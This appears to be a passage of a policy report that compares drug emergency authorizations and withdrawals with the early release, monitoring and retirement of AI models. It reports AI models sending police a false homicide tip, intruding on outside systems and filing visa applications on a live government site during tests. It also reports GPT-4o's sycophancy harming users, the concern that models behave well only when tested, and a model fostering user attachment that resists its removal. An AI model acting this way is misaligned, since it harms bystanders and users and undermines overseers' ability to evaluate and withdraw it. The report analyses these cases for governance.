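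A deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up discovery, which has often been the slowest step. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, two days longer than the hydroxychloroquine authorization lasted.

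Two other cases at Anthropic follow the same pattern. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could also use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models gained access to outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's first search missed one of these incidents.

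| Case | Time until the developer knew | How it came to light | What the developer then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Users' complaints | Restored the earlier version within about 2 days |
| Contractors' unauthorized access to models | Several weeks | An outside tip | Contained it within 90 minutes |
| Missed intrusion of January 2026 | About 7 months | Gathering records for an outside evaluator | Notified those affected |
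| False police tip | About 10 weeks | Anthropic detected it | Notified the police in early October |

People noticed the GPT-4o fault most quickly because everyone who used ChatGPT could see it, while the other faults occurred where few people were looking.

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that could shorten these delays. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. The guidance also covers near-misses. It recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

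But plaintiffs and prosecutors can also use a candid report, which gives companies a reason to write less. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early, candid reports. These could improve on the arrangement in the drug cases, where the PREP Act protected companies from lawsuits without requiring them to find out whether their products worked.

Incident reports on AI systems, like FDA's adverse event reports on hydroxychloroquine, can reveal a new kind of harm but not how common it is. Even complete reports would therefore not replace a randomized trial like RECOVERY.

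One advantage of downloadable models is that outside researchers can test them without the developer's permission. But the developer usually cannot see how people use the copies, so there may be no central record to search when something goes wrong.

### A measurable failure with a known cause

FDA could describe hydroxychloroquine's failure with a death rate, and an antibody's failure with an EC50 and a variant's share of infections. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators can usually quantify failures because they know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways to detect it and estimate its probability. Many of the harms people fear from AI have never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate how likely they are.

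Faulty behavior can be easier to trace to a cause in an AI model than in medicine. OpenAI had a probable explanation for the GPT-4o fault within days, because it had made the changes itself and could compare the two versions. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI could also undo its changes, whereas FDA had no way to reverse the changes in the virus.

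Tracing the harm to users is much harder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Not all of these cases were connected to the April update, and they cannot be used to tell how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI had not been searching conversations for signs of distress. When it later analyzed a sample, 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. Like BARDA's outcome forms for hydroxychloroquine, this figure lacks a comparison group.

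OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also studied 981 people for a month. The heaviest chatbot users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could mean heavy use is harmful, or that people who are already lonely or unwell use a chatbot more.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies contribute to one AI product, whereas a hospital that gave REGEN-COV knew which product it was using. The AI Now Institute notes that it is hard to determine at what stage of a system's development a harm was introduced, and that proving causation is a significant barrier to holding anyone liable.

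Carpenter and Ezell also cite research raising the concern that training may encourage advanced AI models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Laboratory tests of antibodies do not have this problem, because a virus behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. If training does have this effect, a developer cannot safely bring back a withdrawn model just because it now passes the test it once failed.

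A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. In the intrusions that Anthropic reviewed, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. A model's behavior in a supposed simulation, whether good or bad, is uncertain evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Records of ordinary use are better evidence, and developers can collect them much more easily for hosted models.

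### A withdrawal that reaches every copy

Hospitals kept giving antibodies from their own stock after FDA's January 2022 restriction. A developer has far more control over a hosted model. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on the day the US order arrived, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026).

Such a withdrawal can still be incomplete. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the model stayed available through the company's API, which lets other businesses build it into their own products. Business customers could also keep using it in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3. This was a planned retirement, so OpenAI had no need to hurry. But a regulator that ordered a withdrawal would have to specify each of these routes, or customers could keep using the model through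 any it left out.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can delete the official copy and warn users, but it cannot remove the copies they already have. Hydroxychloroquine also stayed available after the FDA revoked its emergency authorization, but patients needed a doctor to prescribe it and a pharmacy to supply it. The leftover antibodies eventually expired, but a model file does not, and anyone who has it can make another copy.

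Users can also alter a downloaded model, which may change its risks and make it hard for the regulator to identify what to withdraw. Carpenter and Ezell add that thieves could steal a hosted model's weights, in which case the developer would lose the control that hosting provides.

Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. About half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that runs on publicly available models and changes its method of attack as it moves between machines. A letter to the developer would not stop such a program once it was running on other people's machines.

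A withdrawal could still persuade some users to stop using a model. Hospital doctors mostly stopped giving hydroxychloroquine although doing so remained lawful, and many businesses would probably stop using a model that its maker had declared unsafe. The people most likely to ignore the warning are those who want the model for what made it unsafe.

### Harm that stops when use stops

Stopping an ineffective drug ends most of the risk of new side effects, though it does not help patients who have already died or missed a better treatment. Switching off an AI system can limit some harms in the same way. It prevents further wrong answers, but people may have already acted on earlier ones.

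Other harms continue after a model is switched off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some ChatGPT users had delusional conversations for a few hours, while others felt the effects for weeks or months. If a model helps someone steal data or find a flaw in a program, switching it off does not return the data or make the attacker forget the flaw. The false homicide tip stayed with the Philadelphia police until Anthropic told them about it, whether or not the model was still running.

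AI also harms people who never chose to use it. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them. Under an EUA, patients must be told that they can refuse the product. The AI Now Institute points out that organizations often use AI systems on other people, and that members of the public may have no way to opt out. A fact sheet for users would not have protected the State Department or the Philadelphia police.

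### An available substitute

Withdrawing sotrovimab did little harm to patients who could take Paxlovid and possibly a great deal to those who had no other treatment. Developers of hosted models usually have a substitute ready because they can restore an older version, which is why OpenAI could act so quickly in April 2025. The quality of the substitute still matters, since the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic.

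Some users do not accept the substitute. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored access within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that 402 (27 percent) expressed attachment to the model, such as companionship. Others had practical complaints, including one user who described losing the model without notice as "a huge blow to business".

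These posts came from people who chose to protest, so they do not show how common such attachment was among all users. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

Users' attachment to a model can be an obstacle to safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its removal. GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems than the model it replaced, yet some users found it colder. FDA faced similar resistance from doctors, patients and governors, but it did not lose revenue when it withdrew a drug. A developer that withdraws a popular model may lose customers to a competitor, which is a reason not to leave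 the decision entirely to the developer.

### An emergency that justifies the risk

When FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, there was an emergency and no adequate alternative, as the EUA law requires. Neither was true of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because ChatGPT already worked and most users would have lost very little by waiting a month for a better personality.

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Competition made growth urgent for OpenAI, but that does not mean a delay would harm the public.

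Defending computer systems is a better candidate for an AI emergency. If attackers already have tools that can find software flaws, defenders remain exposed until they have comparable ones. That would justify giving a model such as Mythos 5 early to people who protect important systems, but not releasing it to everyone at once. A declaration that named the threat and set an end date would make the exception harder to broaden or prolong.

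### A rule for deciding between early release and waiting

A simple rule can bring these conditions together. It is this report's own, and no regulator uses it. Early release beats waiting when:

q·b·D > (1−q)·h·L + r·K

- q is the chance that the product works;
- b is its daily benefit if it works, compared with the best substitute;
- D is the number of days of waiting avoided;
- h is the daily harm if it fails;
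- L is the number of days until withdrawal takes effect;
- r·K is the expected irreversible loss that waiting would have averted, where r is its probability and K its size.

The left side is the expected benefit of having the product sooner. On the right, (1−q)·h·L is the expected harm that ends with withdrawal, and r·K is the expected loss that withdrawal cannot undo.

Suppose that q is 0.5, b is 4, D is 60 and h is 2, all invented values in arbitrary units, and that L is 79, the number of days the hydroxychloroquine authorization lasted. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 4 × 60 = 120, and the expected reversible harm is 0.5 × 2 × 79 = 79, so early release is better unless r·K exceeds 41. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 50,000, r·K is 50, which raises the total expected harm to 129 and makes waiting better.

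Only the time until withdrawal varies between the rows of the table. The last column gives the lowest chance of success at which early release would still be the better choice if there were no irreversible risk.

| Time until withdrawal takes effect | Expected reversible harm | Irreversible loss (r·K) at which waiting starts to win | Chance of success needed if r·K is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days, as with the GPT-4o update | 5 | 115 | 4% |
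| 79 days, as with hydroxychloroquine | 79 | 41 | 40% |
| 1,000 days, for copies that stay in use | 1,000 | Waiting already wins | 89% |

Fast withdrawal helps a lot when the harm is reversible. With r·K at 50, cutting L from 79 days to 5 reduces the right side from 129 to 55, so early release is again the better choice. But if r·K exceeds 120, no withdrawal is fast enough. For a downloaded model, L is the time until people stop using their copies, however quickly the developer deletes its own. The harm may shrink before then if better models replace the model or defenses improve.

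The rule cannot settle a real dispute, because nobody knows r accurately. If the chance of the irreversible loss in the example were one in two thousand instead of one in a thousand, r·K would be 25 and the rule would make early release the better choice. Advocates on either side could choose a value of r that gave the answer they wanted. The rule is more useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about.

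### What early release can teach

Supporters of early release can object that the rule overstates the benefit of waiting, because it assumes that waiting would reveal the flaw. Another month of the same tests would probably have given OpenAI the same good results, but users found the problem in three days. OpenAI later wrote, "Our evals won't catch everything," and added that real-world use helps it spot problems.

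This is a strong objection. If waiting would catch only a quarter of failures, the other three-quarters would still cause harm later. Early release would then cause only about 20 of the 79 units of reversible harm in the example, and it would be the better choice unless r·K exceeded 100. The irreversible loss that waiting averts would probably be smaller too, especially if other available models could cause the same damage.

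Delay also does harm, which is easy to overlook because the people who would have benefited may never know it. The early vaccine authorizations saved many lives, and an AI model that finds software flaws before attackers do could prevent serious losses. For such products, b is large, so each week of delay matters.

But developers can learn from real use without giving the product to everyone. OpenAI took two days to release its update to a service that, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. The company has since said it will sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch. That should help, though volunteers may be more enthusiastic or more resilient than other users.

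A randomized trial would give better evidence, and a large developer could run one quickly. If 0.07 percent of people showed signs of psychosis or mania with the old version of a chatbot, and a new version doubled this to 0.14 percent, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be less than one in 7,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time.

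The trial would have to measure distress as well as approval, and follow people long enough for problems to develop. Participants should know that they are in a trial and be free to leave, as in the RECOVERY trial. Outsiders would also need access to the results, since the developer has a stake in them. Such a trial would be poorly suited to detecting rare dangers, such as an agent that breaks into another company's systems once in millions of tasks. For common harms to users, however, it would supply the comparison group that FDA lacked for patients treated under the hydroxychloroquine EUA.

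Developers who intend to publish a model's weights could first host it in this way and release the weights only after seeing the results. Researchers and small companies that need their own copies would have to wait, and the hosted period would not show what people might do after modifying the model. But developers could still withdraw the model while they were learning the most about it.
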